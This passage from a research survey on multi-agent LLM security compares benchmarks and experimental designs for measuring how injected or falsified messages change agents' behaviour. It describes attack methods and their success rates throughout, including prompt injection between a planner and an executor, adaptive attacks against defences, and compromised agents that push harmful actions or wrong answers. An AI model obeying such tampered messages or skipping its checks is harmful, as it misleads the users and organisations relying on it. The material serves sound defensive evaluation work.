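ACIArena is still useful for testing the set-up of a system. An and colleagues ran an existing attack called CORBA, which blocks agents and spreads from one to the next, on systems with the same topology but different role descriptions. It succeeded almost every time with some descriptions and was largely ineffective with others. The most damaging agent to compromise also depended on the attack's goal. In CAMEL running on GPT-4o, it was the critic when the goal was hijacking, and the agent that specifies the task when the goal was disruption.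 It would therefore be a mistake to test one compromised position and report the result as the robustness of the whole system.

The software is also easy to adapt. It divides a run into a start, repeated steps and a conclusion, and lets researchers add systems, attacks and defences through common interfaces. An evaluator could save every message and action at each step without rewriting the tasks. These records would show how behaviour changes during a run, which is currently assessed at the end.

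### Between a planner and an executor: PEAR

*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses only two agents. A planner breaks the user's request into steps, and an executor carries them out with tools and reports back. The 84 user tasks cover banking, Slack messaging, travel and office work, and are adapted from AgentDojo, a benchmark for single agents. The agents can read and change the state of the environment, such as a calendar or a bank account, and a separate check determines whether each task succeeded.

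The 120 attack tasks are divided equally among harmful actions, privacy leaks and exhausting the system's resources. To test the inside of the system, Dong and colleagues combined the 84 user tasks with the harmful and privacy attacks, which gives 1,680 attacked tasks. They left out resource exhaustion because those attacks count as successful when the run times out or retries too many times, and an injection already lengthens the run. This exclusion is sensible, and the same reasoning applies to any success check that would be triggered by adding any text to a message, because such a check doesn't measure the attack.

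Dong and colleagues added the malicious text at one of three points: the planner's first input, the planner's message to the executor, or the executor's report to the planner. In a separate test, they changed an agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that define its job. These are the success rates for harmful actions when the agents ran on GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano:

| Where the attacker adds text | Who reads it | Success rate |
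|---|---|---|
| The planner's first input | Planner | 82.0% |
| The executor's report to the planner | Planner | 76.1% |
| The planner's message to the executor | Executor | 60.6% |

Dong and colleagues group all three under attacks on the communication flow, but the planner's first input does not come from another agent. For an attacker who can only change messages between the two agents, the relevant rates are 60.6% for the instructions and 76.1% for the report. The attack on the report may have done better because the planner reads the report and can then change the rest of the plan. An evaluator who tampers only with instructions to the executor may therefore underestimate the effect of tampering with reports.

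The attacks in PEAR attach a malicious instruction to the original message. A falsified fact contains no instruction, so an executor trained to ignore unexpected commands might resist these attacks and still believe a false fact. To test a threat model about falsified facts, the evaluator would have to write new edits.

Dong and colleagues also found that systems that did better on user tasks were more vulnerable to attacks, but the evidence is thin. GPT-5 with GPT-5-nano had a utility of about 72% and an attack success rate of 82.5%, while GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini had about 70% and 81.0%, and the difference in attack success is smaller than the reported error. Still, the finding is consistent with the CAMEL result, because a system that follows instructions poorly also follows malicious ones poorly. Attack success rates are easier to interpret when the systems being compared perform about equally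 well on the clean tasks.

PEAR's utility tests covered GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, but its attack tests covered only GPT and Gemini models. The environment can give memory to both agents, to the planner alone or to neither. Giving the planner memory raised utility by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points. In all the attack experiments, each agent had its own memory. The memory holds earlier steps of the same task, so PEAR would have to be modified to show drift from one task to the next.

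For the injected runs, Dong and colleagues report whether the attack reached its goal, but not how well the user's task went. This would be easy to add, since every user task already has its own check. It takes more work to find out whether the planner revised its plan, asked the executor for confirmation, or noticed the extra instruction and carried on. That requires saving the messages and comparing them with those from a clean run.

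### Harmful actions by other agents: BAD-ACTS

BAD-ACTS, which Yang and colleagues include in their audit, tests whether an adversarial agent can induce harmful actions in a multi-agent system. It measures the behaviour of honest agents more directly than the collusion test in TAMAS, provided the attacker does not control the agent that carries out the action. An evaluator should record harmful actions by the compromised agent separately from those by other agents. If the compromised agent uses its own tool to carry out the action, the result reflects its permissions, not its influence on other agents.

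Yang and colleagues list BAD-ACTS as a benchmark that tests both attacks and defences, uses full traces, gives an exact address for its materials, and has a fixed set of agents. It compares runs with different attacks or components, so it has some of the controls that a behavioural study needs.

The limits come from counting an attack as successful only if it leads to a harmful action. Such an action is easy to recognise in a trace and, unlike a model's opinion of a conversation, usually leaves little room for dispute. But an attack can change an honest agent's behaviour a great deal without causing a harmful action. Suppose the adversarial agent persuades the checker to approve a payment, but the buyer fails to complete it because an account number is missing. A test for the harmful payment would record a failed attack, even though the checker failed to do its job. To catch this, the evaluator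 would record the checker's approval and the steps before it as separate outcomes.

An agent might also take the harmful action without any attack, for instance because its instructions are unclear. The same task therefore also has to run with an ordinary agent in place of the adversarial one. Removing the adversarial agent without replacing it would also remove its contribution to the task, which might itself change how the other agents behave.

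### Shared boards and a joint score: Terrarium

Unlike the benchmarks above, Terrarium, the environment by Nakamura and colleagues in which agents post to shared boards, gives the agents a joint objective that software can compute. This objective measures how good a solution is, not just whether the task succeeded, so an attack that makes the agents choose a worse solution worsens their score even when the solution is acceptable.

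Suppose that n agents make a set of decisions a, and that each agent's user gets a value uᵢ(a) from them. A simple joint score, and a simple measure of the damage, would then be:

$$U(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(a), \qquad \text{loss} = \frac{U(a_{\text{clean}}) - U(a_{\text{attacked}})}{U_{\text{best}}}$$

U_best is the highest score that any set of decisions could reach. Dividing by it makes tasks with different scales comparable.

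Take three assistants that have to find a meeting time for their users. (This example is hypothetical.) The users rate the possible days as follows:

| Day | User A | User B | User C | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 9 | 8 | 7 | 24 |
| Wednesday | 4 | 10 | 10 | 24 |
| Thursday | 6 | 5 | 7 | 18 |

In the clean run, the assistants settle on Tuesday. In the attacked run, a false post claims that no room is free on Tuesday or Wednesday, and they settle on Thursday. All three users attend the meeting in both runs, so a test of task success shows no difference, but the joint score falls by 25%, from 24 to 18.

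Now suppose the false post mentions only Tuesday, and the assistants move to Wednesday. The joint score is still 24, but User A has lost five points. An attacker working for User C would want this result. Evaluations should therefore report individual scores alongside the joint score, especially if the attacker wants to benefit one participant rather than damage the group.

The boards help explain how such a loss came about. Reading a board takes a tool call, so the evaluator can tell from the log whether an assistant fetched the board after the false post appeared, and so was exposed to it. The evaluator can then check whether the assistant repeated the claim, challenged it or changed its proposal. The evaluator can also compare what the assistants agreed to on the board with what they did.

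Yang and colleagues list two kinds of attacker for Terrarium: a member of the system, and someone who controls a shared component. Terrarium is therefore well suited to testing whether the same false content has a different effect when a compromised agent posts it than when an attacker inserts it into an honest agent's post. For a fair comparison, the content, timing and readers should be the same in both cases.

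The append-only boards make it harder to interpret how long an effect lasts. If the assistants are still repeating the claim after ten rounds, that may be because they keep rereading it, not because they remember it. A system that shows its agents only recent messages might recover sooner. Terrarium's approach also works best where people can put numbers on outcomes, as with schedules. It would be much harder to write a joint objective for a useful legal memo.

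### What each benchmark leaves to add

| Benchmark | How the attack gets in | What decides the result | What to add for behavioural change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMAS | The user's request, tool outputs or compromised agents | Tool calls and a model's reading of the logs | Clean runs of the attacked tasks, and a separate count for honest agents |
| ACIArena | Inputs, agent profiles or altered messages | The final response | Every agent's messages and actions |
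| PEAR | Text added to inputs, messages or system prompts | Checks on the output and the environment | Task success under attack, and the receiving agent's next steps |
| BAD-ACTS | An adversarial agent | Harmful actions | Changes that stop short of a harmful action |
| Terrarium | A compromised member or shared component | A computable joint objective | Individual scores, and what each agent read |

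Success rates from different rows don't belong in one ranking, since they count different events.

### What fixed membership leaves out

In 42 of the 44 works that Yang and colleagues audited, the set of agents stays fixed throughout a run. The other two allow a limited number of new agents to start during the run, but under a single administrator. All five benchmarks above have a fixed set of agents.

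Keeping the set of agents fixed is reasonable for a controlled experiment, because two runs are hard to compare if a new agent joins only one of them. But the evaluation then begins after someone has decided which agents belong to the system and which to trust. Yang and colleagues point out that such tests provide little evidence about how agents join, how trust changes during a run or how a system revokes access.

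Suppose the company in the purchase example lets suppliers' agents join when it asks for quotes. A new agent says that it represents a known supplier and that the usual payment details have changed. The planner has to decide whether to believe it. A good result in a test with fixed membership doesn't show how well the planner makes that decision, because the supplier's agent is present from the start and the planner's instructions describe its role.

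Fixed membership makes it just as hard to test what happens after an agent leaves. If the company discovers that the supplier's agent is dishonest and removes it, the false payment details may still be in the planner's notes, and the planner may have started another agent and given it the same notes. An evaluator would want to know whether the honest agents keep using the details, and for how long. If agents never leave, the evaluator can't distinguish the attack's lasting effects from the effects of the attacker's continued presence.

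These cases can still have a clean run, in which the same agents join and leave at the same points but the newcomer is honest. Comparing the attacked run with one in which nobody joins would mix the effect of the attack with the effect of having an extra agent.

Fixed membership is one simplification, and the choice of task is another. Ten of the 44 works use deception games or negotiation, and many others use synthetic tasks with roles set in advance. For example, a sample tool in TAMAS (Kavathekar et al.) takes no input and always reports that a post was published. A test with this tool can record whether an agent used it, but can't show whether the agent would have checked a claim against independent evidence, because the tool provides none.

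### Reuse, extend or build

Reusing a benchmark unchanged makes sense when its attacker matches the threat model and its success check matches the property the evaluator wants to protect. A team that needs to know whether tampered messages make a coding system produce a forbidden request could take the relevant cases from ACIArena. The result would be comparable with the published ones if the models, roles and settings are the same. The tests in ACIArena and TAMAS mostly used models from 2024 and early 2025, so it's safer to rerun the older model as well when comparing a current model with a published result.

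Ready-made attacks are less suitable for testing a new defence, because a low success rate may only show that nobody has adapted the attacks to it yet. An and colleagues developed a defence that keeps only the task-related parts of each agent's output. Hijacking succeeded against the protected AutoGen system in 6.67% of cases, but the rate rose to 36.67% after they adapted the attacks to the defence.

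A defence that protects against one attack goal can also make another easier to achieve. In coding tests on MetaGPT, repeating the user's task after the incoming text cut hijacking from 79.4% to 10.0% but raised exfiltration from 60.4% to 71.6%. Researchers who used only the part of a benchmark that the defence was designed for would have missed this increase.

Adding behavioural logging is the better option when a benchmark's tasks and attacks fit but its published measures cover only the outcome. ACIArena and PEAR are good candidates. The evaluator keeps the existing success check and saves what each agent received, sent and did. Each attacked task also needs a clean version, which is the same task without the attack. The 100 harmless tasks in TAMAS can't serve as clean versions of its 300 attacked ones because they are different tasks. The evaluator would have to remove the attack from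 each adversarial case and run it again.

The extra logging should not change the agents' behaviour. Asking the checker mid-run whether it believes the finance department approved the order may prompt it to verify the approval. Saving the messages and tool calls in the background avoids this. Before running hundreds of cases, it's worth trying the logger on a few and checking by hand that it records both the original and altered versions of a message.

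A new environment is worth building when adding logs to an existing benchmark wouldn't produce the behaviour of interest. This can happen if agents have to verify claims but the existing tools contain no evidence to check them against, if agents join and leave the group, or if the attack is meant to work over several sessions but the benchmark resets between sessions. A new environment is also worth building if the protected property depends on the organisation's own rules, such as who may approve an order.

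Yang and colleagues recommend that benchmarks for comparing systems let researchers change one factor at a time and have documented interfaces for adding new parts. Each run should record the model, the execution settings, the state of the environment and the version of the program that checks the result. These practices are also useful in a small in-house environment, because they help researchers tell whether a change in the results came from a new model or a new checking program.

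None of the five benchmarks fits the purchase example without changes. PEAR comes closest, because an attacker can alter messages between agents that work with a persistent environment. But it has no separate checker, and its attacks add instructions, whereas the example requires a false claim. A small new environment would be enough, with three agents, a purchasing policy, supplier records that include some wrong prices, and an approval log. The evaluator should first confirm that, without an attack, the system handles most orders correctly and the checker catches the wrong prices. If the checker rarely opens the records even then, it provides little protection for a false message to remove.

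## Designing the comparison between clean and attacked runs

Clean and attacked runs of a multi-agent system can differ for many reasons besides the altered message, so most of the design work goes into isolating the message's effect.

### The procedure

In the purchase example, the procedure looks like this:

1. Fix the task and the system. This covers the user's request, the supplier records, the models, the agents' instructions and tools, the topology and the limit on rounds. The evaluator also writes down the attack goal, which here is that the checker tells the buyer to go ahead without logging an approval.
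2. Run the task clean. Save the trace, and also the state of the whole system just before the planner's message reaches the checker.
3. Restore that state and deliver the altered message, with its false claim that finance has approved the purchase.
4. Let the checker and the buyer run normally. They can believe the claim, ignore it, question it or pass it on.
5. Compare what the two agents did in the clean and attacked runs, then repeat all this many times and on many tasks.

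The environment needs to be restored between runs, which is easy to forget. If the clean run left an order for twenty monitors in the database, the checker in the attacked run may find it and reject the new order as a duplicate. Live tools can also return different data in the second run. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) uses simulated tools that always give the same output for the same input, so any difference between runs comes from the model. *AgentCheck* (2026), a workbench for testing single agents, records the tool responses from a clean run and replays them with exactly one changed. A recording only covers calls made during the clean run, so if the agent makes a different call, a working tool has to respond.

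If the evaluator instead starts the attacked run from the beginning, the planner might write a different order. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) avoids this by generating the earlier agents' work once, freezing it, and giving the last agent different versions of the message. The results then depend on the frozen messages, so the evaluator needs many of them. If an attack alters messages in several rounds, the two runs can share only the part before the first alteration.

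Both runs must also test the same task. *What Counts as the Same Task?* (Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to pay an invoice. If a hostile note in the invoice says to pay someone else, the original payee is still correct, and an agent that follows the note has failed. If the edit changes the trusted payee record, the agent has a new task, and paying the new payee is correct. Separating these cases can change results a lot. When a similarity check decided which edited cases to count, attacks on one model seemed to succeed on all 64 tasks. After the researchers removed the cases where the task itself had changed, the number fell to 26. In the purchase example, the evaluator should therefore score both runs against the user's original request and the unaltered supplier records.

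### One channel at a time: MESA

In MESA, Li and colleagues use this procedure on a large scale to find the channels where false information does the most damage. They run each task clean, then rerun it, attacking each channel in turn. A language model replaces the messages on the attacked channel with relevant but incorrect information. The attack goal is the same for every channel, but the wording depends on the original message and the sender's role. All later agents run normally, so the false information may spread through other channels.

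The experiments cover six named topologies and two random ones, five open-weight models and three kinds of task. In 20 customer service tasks, five agents decide on refunds, exchanges and repairs, and each agent sees only the records its role requires. In 50 programming tasks, the agents have different roles but all see the same specification. In 75 debate tasks, identical agents all see the same question.

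In customer service, attacks turned correct results wrong at average rates ranging from about 35% in a chain to about 10% in a complete graph. In debate, the average rate reached only 7%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference between the two settings to how much each agent can check for itself.

Attack success also varied a lot between channels in the same system. In customer service, the most damaging 20% of channels accounted for 59% of the successful attacks. An evaluator who tests only one channel could therefore judge the same system robust or fragile, depending on the channel.

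Testing every channel takes many runs. A five-agent complete graph has 20 channels, so testing each one on 20 tasks takes 400 attacked runs per model, and the whole study took about 240,000 task executions. MESA's score is meant to reduce the number of attacked runs by ranking channels using only the graph and clean runs. In customer service, the top 10% of channels on this ranking covered 33.9% of successful attacks, compared with 15.5% for a random choice. In programming, where the agents share the specification, the ranking beat random choice by only 1.2 percentage points.

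MESA's success rates are hard to compare across systems because they count only the tasks that the system gets right in the clean run. Llama-3.1-8B got 75% of the customer service tasks right in a star topology but 40% in a hierarchy, so its success rate is based on fifteen tasks in the star and eight in the hierarchy, and the eight may well be easier. It would be fairer to use only the tasks that the model gets right in both. Comparing models is also difficult because the same model runs the agents and writes the false messages, so a stronger model might be better at both resisting lies and telling them.

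An evaluator of behaviour can keep MESA's design, but needs a measure that also catches changes like the skipped approval in the purchase example.

### Control runs

If the checker opens the supplier's record in the clean run but skips it in the attacked run, the false claim may be the cause. There are also other explanations, and different control runs test for them.

| Control | What the checker receives | What it means if the checker skips its checks as often as under attack |
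|---|---|---|
| A second clean run | The planner's message, unchanged | The checker sometimes skips them anyway |
| A harmless paraphrase | The same order in different words | Any rewording has this effect |
| An unrelated false message | The order, plus a false claim from another task, such as a confirmed hotel booking | Any odd or false addition has this effect |
| A single-agent version | No message, because one agent does all three jobs and finds the false claim in its notes | The effect doesn't depend on agents communicating |

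#### Clean against clean

Agents vary even when nobody attacks them. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran single coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. Even at a temperature of 0, where the model should always choose the most likely next word, one agent's score ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% because of small numerical differences in how the software processes requests. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text.

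Results on individual tasks vary more between runs than the total score does. At its usual temperature, one agent in the same study could solve 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five, so more than a third of the tasks would have mixed results. If an evaluator takes the tasks that an agent solved in one clean run and counts every later failure as a successful attack, many of these tasks will seem to show a successful attack even if there was none. MESA's agents run at temperature 0, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

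The remedy is to calculate the same measure for pairs of clean runs and treat the result as the floor. In Zhu's experiments, three runs with identical prompts led to different actions in 14 of 192 cases, which implies a rate of between 5% and 7% for any two runs. When Zhu changed only the name of a message's sender, the agent's action changed in 60 of 959 cases, or 6.3%. That is within the range for identical prompts, so the changes look like ordinary randomness rather than a response to who sent the message.

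Tests of defences need this control too. Li and colleagues tested a detector that withholds suspicious messages, after which the system regenerates the rest of the run. Some attacks would fail on a second try by chance, so the researchers also reran the same cases without withholding anything and used those results to adjust the detector's.

#### Paraphrases and unrelated messages

An attack that rewrites a message usually changes its length, tone and layout as well as its facts. The same model that writes the attacks should therefore write the paraphrase control, keeping every fact from the original message and roughly matching the length of the attack message.

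Similarity scores like MAST's are a poor way to check that the facts are intact. Shahriyar and colleagues tested thresholds on such scores using four embedding models. The thresholds accepted 75% to 100% of edits that changed the task, such as swapping the payee, but rejected 24% to 45% of hostile notes that left the task unchanged. It's safer to list the facts that matter (the item, quantity, price, supplier and approval status) and check each one.

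The evaluator can create the unrelated message by shuffling real messages between test cases, which keeps the style and length realistic. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) does this while keeping the receiver's prompt and private information fixed, and in one test ensures that the swapped message comes from a case with a different answer. Its agents exchange internal model states instead of text, but text messages can be shuffled the same way.

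Irrelevant messages can change a model's answers. In one experiment in *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026), a message written for a different question changed 49 of the receiving model's answers from right to wrong and 66 from wrong to right. An attack that changed a similar number of answers would therefore not show that the model believed the attacker.

If the attack has a larger effect than these controls, the evaluator can test parts of the message separately. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) compares the original message with a version containing only the facts and reasoning and another containing only the suggested answer. This helps determine whether the receiver is following an argument or copying a conclusion.

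#### Why deleting the message is a different test

Zhu's results show why comparing the altered message with no message at all is misleading, even though it might seem simpler. In these experiments, the last agent in a team of four could check the prerequisites (such as an approval) before acting, act directly or do nothing. Zhu then tried the chosen action in two simulated worlds, one with the prerequisite in place and one without it. The messages were mostly ordinary recommendations from another agent, not attacks.

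| Message | Policy violations when the prerequisite is missing | Tasks completed when it is in place |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 96.5% |
| Neutral filler in the same format | 5.0% | 65.9% |
| None | 1.0% | 55.9% |

The agent did less of everything without a message, which partly explains its low rate of violations. In tasks where the agent needed information from the message, hiding the message reduced safe completion from 88.7% to 14.6%. The baseline for message tampering should therefore be the honest message. Deleting the message or replacing it with filler is still useful for measuring how much the receiver relies on the channel.

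These averages also combine opposite effects. In a follow-up, Zhu separated the messages by what they recommended. When the message said to act directly, the agent violated the policy in 218 of 219 cases, compared with 21 of 219 when neutral text replaced it. When the message said to check first, there were no violations, compared with 39 of 713 with neutral text. Zhu designed this analysis after seeing earlier results, so it is exploratory, but it is a good reason to break results down by what the altered message recommends.

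#### A single-agent version

Some attacks work in multi-agent systems only because they work on the underlying model. Yang and colleagues call an effect inherited if it stays much the same without interaction between agents, and amplified if interaction makes it more likely, more persistent or more harmful. Other effects appear only when agents are combined, and some of these, such as collusion, cannot be defined for a single agent.

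A single-agent run can separate inherited from amplified effects, but few evaluations include one. Yang and colleagues audited 21 works that studied these effects and found that only 6 compared the system with a single agent. The other 15 show that an attack succeeds in a multi-agent system, but not whether it would work as well against a single agent.

When a single-agent version would be meaningless, the evaluator can keep all the agents and vary the relation between them, for example by removing a channel or changing how the agents coordinate. Of the 36 works that studied such effects, 12 did something like this. (The two groups overlap, since the audit covers 44 works.)

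A good single-agent version is hard to build. Zhu gave one agent four passes at each task, with the same number of model calls as a team of four. The single agent violated the policy in 0.7% of cases, compared with 21.4% for the team, and completed almost as many tasks. But it received no recommendation and had all the policy information in one context, so Zhu doesn't attribute the difference to the team structure.

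The single agent in the purchase example should have the same records and tools as the three agents together, and should read the same false claim. If it skips the check as often as the team does, the problem is probably how the model treats claims of approval, so rearranging the team is unlikely to help much.

### Matched repetitions and seeds

Because of this randomness, both conditions need several runs. *DIBench* (Hu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to pair them. It tests single agents that operate phone apps and choose between products, hotels or restaurants. The attacker wants the agent to choose a particular item and can change only what appears on the screen, such as an item's title.

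Every attacked screen has a clean twin with the same instruction and the same history. The agent sees each version ten times. Each attacked run has a clean partner with the same random seed, a number that determines the random choices the software makes. An attack succeeds only if the attacked run picks the target and its clean partner doesn't:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{nR}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{r=1}^{R} a_{ir}\,(1-c_{ir})$$

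Here n is the number of attacked cases and R is the number of repetitions. The value of a is 1 if the attacked run picks the target, and c is 1 if the clean run does.

Each attacked run needs a matching clean run because the agent might have chosen the attacker's item anyway. Comparing the two also shows effects that a completion rate would hide. With one agent, in 45.8% of pairs, the agent picked the attacker's item in the attacked run but not in the clean run. Yet the share of runs that ended in a choice rose from 42.0% to 72.4% under attack, and the share of correct choices rose from 28.4% to 46.9%, so by those measures the attack improved the agent's performance.

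This formula relies on the seeds to make paired runs identical apart from the attack's effects. Suppose an attack has no effect, and the agent picks the target 20% of the time by chance. If the paired runs are identical, the formula gives zero. If they are independent, it gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%. Subtracting the cases where only the clean run picks the target solves this, because the result is then the difference between the two rates. There can be many such cases. When Zhu hid the message, 209 violations disappeared but 31 new ones appeared.

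In a multi-agent system, using the same seed can't keep two runs identical after the first altered message. A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers that the software uses to pick each word from the model's probabilities, but those probabilities depend on the context. Once the checker has read a different message, the same random number can pick a different word, which changes the context for every word after it. If the checker's reply is longer, it also uses more random numbers, so an agent that shares the sequence will start from a different place in it. The buyer then gets a different message, perhaps in a different round, and the runs diverge further.

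Even a single agent diverges quickly from its original run after a forced change. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the first action a web agent had chosen and ran the agent again. On each of the next three steps, the agent chose the same action as in the original run in only 22% to 28% of cases.

Some model providers don't give repeatable results. In *The Price of an Explanation* (2026), eight runs with the same seed and starting samples still produced different scores on 23 of 120 tasks.

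Seeds are still worth matching, because they can give both runs the same starting environment. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) uses them this way, but notes that its model provider isn't deterministic. Even with matched seeds, the fifth message in one run may be about something different from the fifth message in the other, so the evaluator should compare something that has a clear answer in any run, such as whether the checker opened the supplier's record before telling the buyer to go ahead.

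### Checking exposure

In AgentDojo, the attacker plants text in places such as files or Slack messages, and the agent sees it only if a tool returns it. Shahriyar and colleagues measured how often this happens, counting a run as exposed when the tool messages shown to the model contain the planted text. Only 1,089 of 2,592 hostile runs (42%) were exposed, so the agent had no chance to resist or obey the attack in the other 1,503.

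This evidence comes from single-agent tests of four small models, which often failed the tasks even without an attack. In banking, they completed between 2 and 6 of the 12 clean tasks, depending on the model and prompt. An agent that gives up early may never open the poisoned file, so more capable agents may well have higher exposure.

Message tampering puts the altered text on its way to the receiver, so exposure should usually be higher. It still isn't certain. The software may shorten a long history before the model sees it, a coordinator may summarise the message, or an agent may never read the board where the message appears. The evaluator should therefore search the exact text that went into each model call, since a delivery log shows only that the message was sent. (Li and colleagues use "exposure" for something else, namely whether a particular attacker can reach a channel.)

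Suppose that 42 of 100 attacked runs are exposed, meaning that an agent reads the attack text, and the attack succeeds in 21 of those 42. The success rate is 21% over all attacked runs and 50% over exposed runs. Both are worth reporting, because the first measures the risk to this system, including the chance that the attack never reaches an agent, and the second measures how often the attack succeeds once an agent has read it.

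A careful checker opens more files, so it is more likely to be exposed to the planted text and perhaps also more likely to question it. Comparing exposed attacked runs with all clean runs would therefore mix the effect of the attack with the effect of the checker's carefulness. It is fairer to compare them only with clean runs in which the checker opened the same file and found harmless text there. The two groups are alike up to that point, because the planted text can't influence the checker before the checker reads it.

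This works only for the first agent to read the text. Whether the buyer sees the false claim depends on how the checker handles it, so the buyer is exposed mostly in runs where the checker let the claim through.

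## Measuring changes in beliefs and answers

A trace can show that the checker skipped its checks after receiving the false claim that finance had approved the order, but that alone doesn't show whether the checker believed the claim or just missed a step. The evaluator can test this directly by asking the checker whether finance has approved the order, both before and after the message arrives.

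### Recording a belief

The simplest measure is an agent's stated answer, such as "approved" or "not approved". Answers are easy to score, but they don't show changes in confidence. A checker that goes from nearly certain to barely convinced that the order lacks approval will answer "not approved" both times.

Changes in an agent's beliefs can be measured using probabilities. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali et al., 2026) has each agent write down in every round how likely it thinks each of the five possible answers is, for example 10%, 80%, 5%, 1% and 4%. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu et al., 2026) instead calculates confidence from the probabilities that the model gave to the words of its answer, and found only a modest difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. High confidence is therefore weak evidence that the agent is right, and it's safer to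 compare the same agent's confidence across matched runs.

If the question is which agent is lying, the evaluator can ask the honest agent to rank the suspects or to rate how much it suspects each one. Ratings are usually worth the small extra effort because a ranking doesn't change when an attack makes the agent much more suspicious of its top suspect.

### Asking can change the answer

Models often change their answers just because someone asks again. Hao and colleagues had five GPT-4o agents separately answer multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Each agent then answered 1,040 questions on which the agents had disagreed again under three conditions, starting from the same first answer in each.

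| What the agent saw before answering again | Share of answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the other agents | 37.0% |
| The other agents' answers | 46.9% |
| Their answers and reasoning | 50.6% |

Without the first condition, an evaluator would attribute all of the 46.9% to the other agents, even though more than half of the agents that changed after seeing the others' answers also changed without seeing them. The 37% baseline is probably higher than it would be on easier questions, because it comes from questions that had already split the group. Each model also needs its own baseline, since the rate on the same benchmark ranged from 11.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74.1% for Qwen3-Plus.

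The wording of the second question also affects how many answers change. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Hao and colleagues found that 8.8% of answers changed when they told the model to answer again, and 16.7% when they told it to reconsider. So "What is the approval status of this order?" is a better question than "Are you sure that finance approved this?"

The safest approach is to question the checker outside the conversation. The evaluator pauses the run, copies the checker with its full context, asks the copy the question and then deletes the copy, so the original checker never sees the question. The evaluator has to do this at the same points in the clean and attacked runs, and it's worth asking several copies because a single answer may be a fluke.

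An agent's private answer can also differ from what it tells the other agents. In *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) compare the transcript of a discussion with the agents' private responses before and after it. If the checker tells the buyer that the order is approved but privately answers that it isn't, the attack has changed what the checker says but may not have changed what it believes.

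Abedini and colleagues instead have every agent state its answer and its probabilities in each round, as part of the conversation. Clean and attacked runs remain comparable because both include this step. But agents that must commit to an answer every round may behave differently from agents that are never asked for one.

### The flip rate

Abedini and colleagues measure how often an attacker turns right answers into wrong ones. They first run the system without an attacker and keep only the questions that every honest agent answers correctly in the last round. On those questions, they then count the honest agents that start with the right answer in the attacked run and end with a wrong one:

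$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{|H|\,|Q^+|}\sum_{q\in Q^+}\;\sum_{\substack{i\in H\\ r_{i,q,0}=y_q}} \mathbb{1}\left[r_{i,q,T}\neq y_q\right]$$

H is the set of honest agents and Q⁺ is the set of questions kept. The correct answer to question q is y, and r is the answer agent i gives in round 0 (before it has read any messages) or in the final round T. 𝟙 equals 1 if the final answer is wrong and 0 otherwise. Abedini and colleagues call this measure the attack success rate, but "flip rate" is clearer because an attack can have goals other than flipping answers.

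Suppose that three honest agents answer ten questions, and that all three end up right on eight of them in the clean run. That leaves 3 × 8 = 24 pairs of an agent and a question. In the attacked run, they turn out like this:

| | Ends right | Ends wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starts right | 14 | 6 |
| Starts wrong | 3 | 1 |

The formula gives 6/24 = 25%, but the paper's text describes the rate as a fraction of the honest agents that started with the correct answer, which would be 6/20 = 30%. The denominators differ because an agent can start with a wrong answer and reach the correct one by the end of the clean run. Either denominator is defensible, but the evaluator has to state which one they used.

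The flip rate also leaves out the agent that started wrong and stayed wrong. In the clean run, every honest agent ended up right on all eight questions, so without the attacker, discussion would probably have corrected this agent too. Preventing a correction does as much damage as causing an error, so it should be counted separately.

Two other choices affect the rate. The first is to count any wrong final answer as a flip, even if the attacker argued for a different one, so it helps to also record how many agents adopted the attacker's answer. The second is to test only questions that every honest agent gets right. This excludes questions the agents were already unsure about, on which an attacker might have succeeded most easily.

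### One stubborn agent among five honest ones

In the main experiments by Abedini and colleagues, six agents discuss each question for ten rounds. One compromised agent is instructed to present a randomly chosen wrong answer as its own belief and defend it against all objections. The agents run on six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B.

The agents answer 100 questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, and 100 from ToolBench, where they have to choose the right software tool for a request. The ToolBench questions name the tools without fully describing them, so the agents have little to check a false claim against.

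Averaged over the models and both tasks, the flip rate was 65% when the attacker was at the centre of a star, 33% in a complete graph and 24% when the attacker was at the edge of a star. An attacker at the centre of a star writes every message that the honest agents read. These averages don't show whether agents were easier to mislead about tools than about everyday facts.

These rates also depend on the honest agents' instructions, which specified how readily they should change their minds and how assertively they should argue. Making the honest agents more stubborn and persuasive generally lowered the flip rate, but had little effect on Ministral-3-14B, the smallest model. An agent without such instructions could well have a different rate.

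### Flips in the other direction

A defence that makes agents ignore each other will reduce changes from right to wrong answers, but it will also stop agents from correcting one another. Hao and colleagues tested this by predicting which agents were likely to adopt another agent's answer and telling the 20% most likely to do so to think independently. In that group, changes from right to wrong fell by 1.4 percentage points, but changes from wrong to right fell by 2.1 points. Both estimates are imprecise, and accuracy did not detectably improve. Reporting only the fall in right-to-wrong changes would therefore have made the defence look more effective than the full results suggest.

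In 960 cases, an agent kept its answer when asked again alone but switched to another agent's answer after seeing it. Of these switches, 295 went from right to wrong, 349 from wrong to right, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. The last group doesn't affect accuracy, but it matters if the attacker wants a specific wrong answer.

Flips can also cancel out across a group. The agents' majority vote was right on 77.35% of all 4,900 questions both after they read each other's reasoning and after each agent reconsidered alone. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasoning corrected 107 group answers and made another 107 wrong.

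An agent with a wrong answer can learn the right one from other agents only if at least one of them has it. Among agents that started wrong and kept their answer when asked alone, 49.2% had no such agent to learn from. The evaluator should therefore report how many agents could have been corrected as well as how many were.

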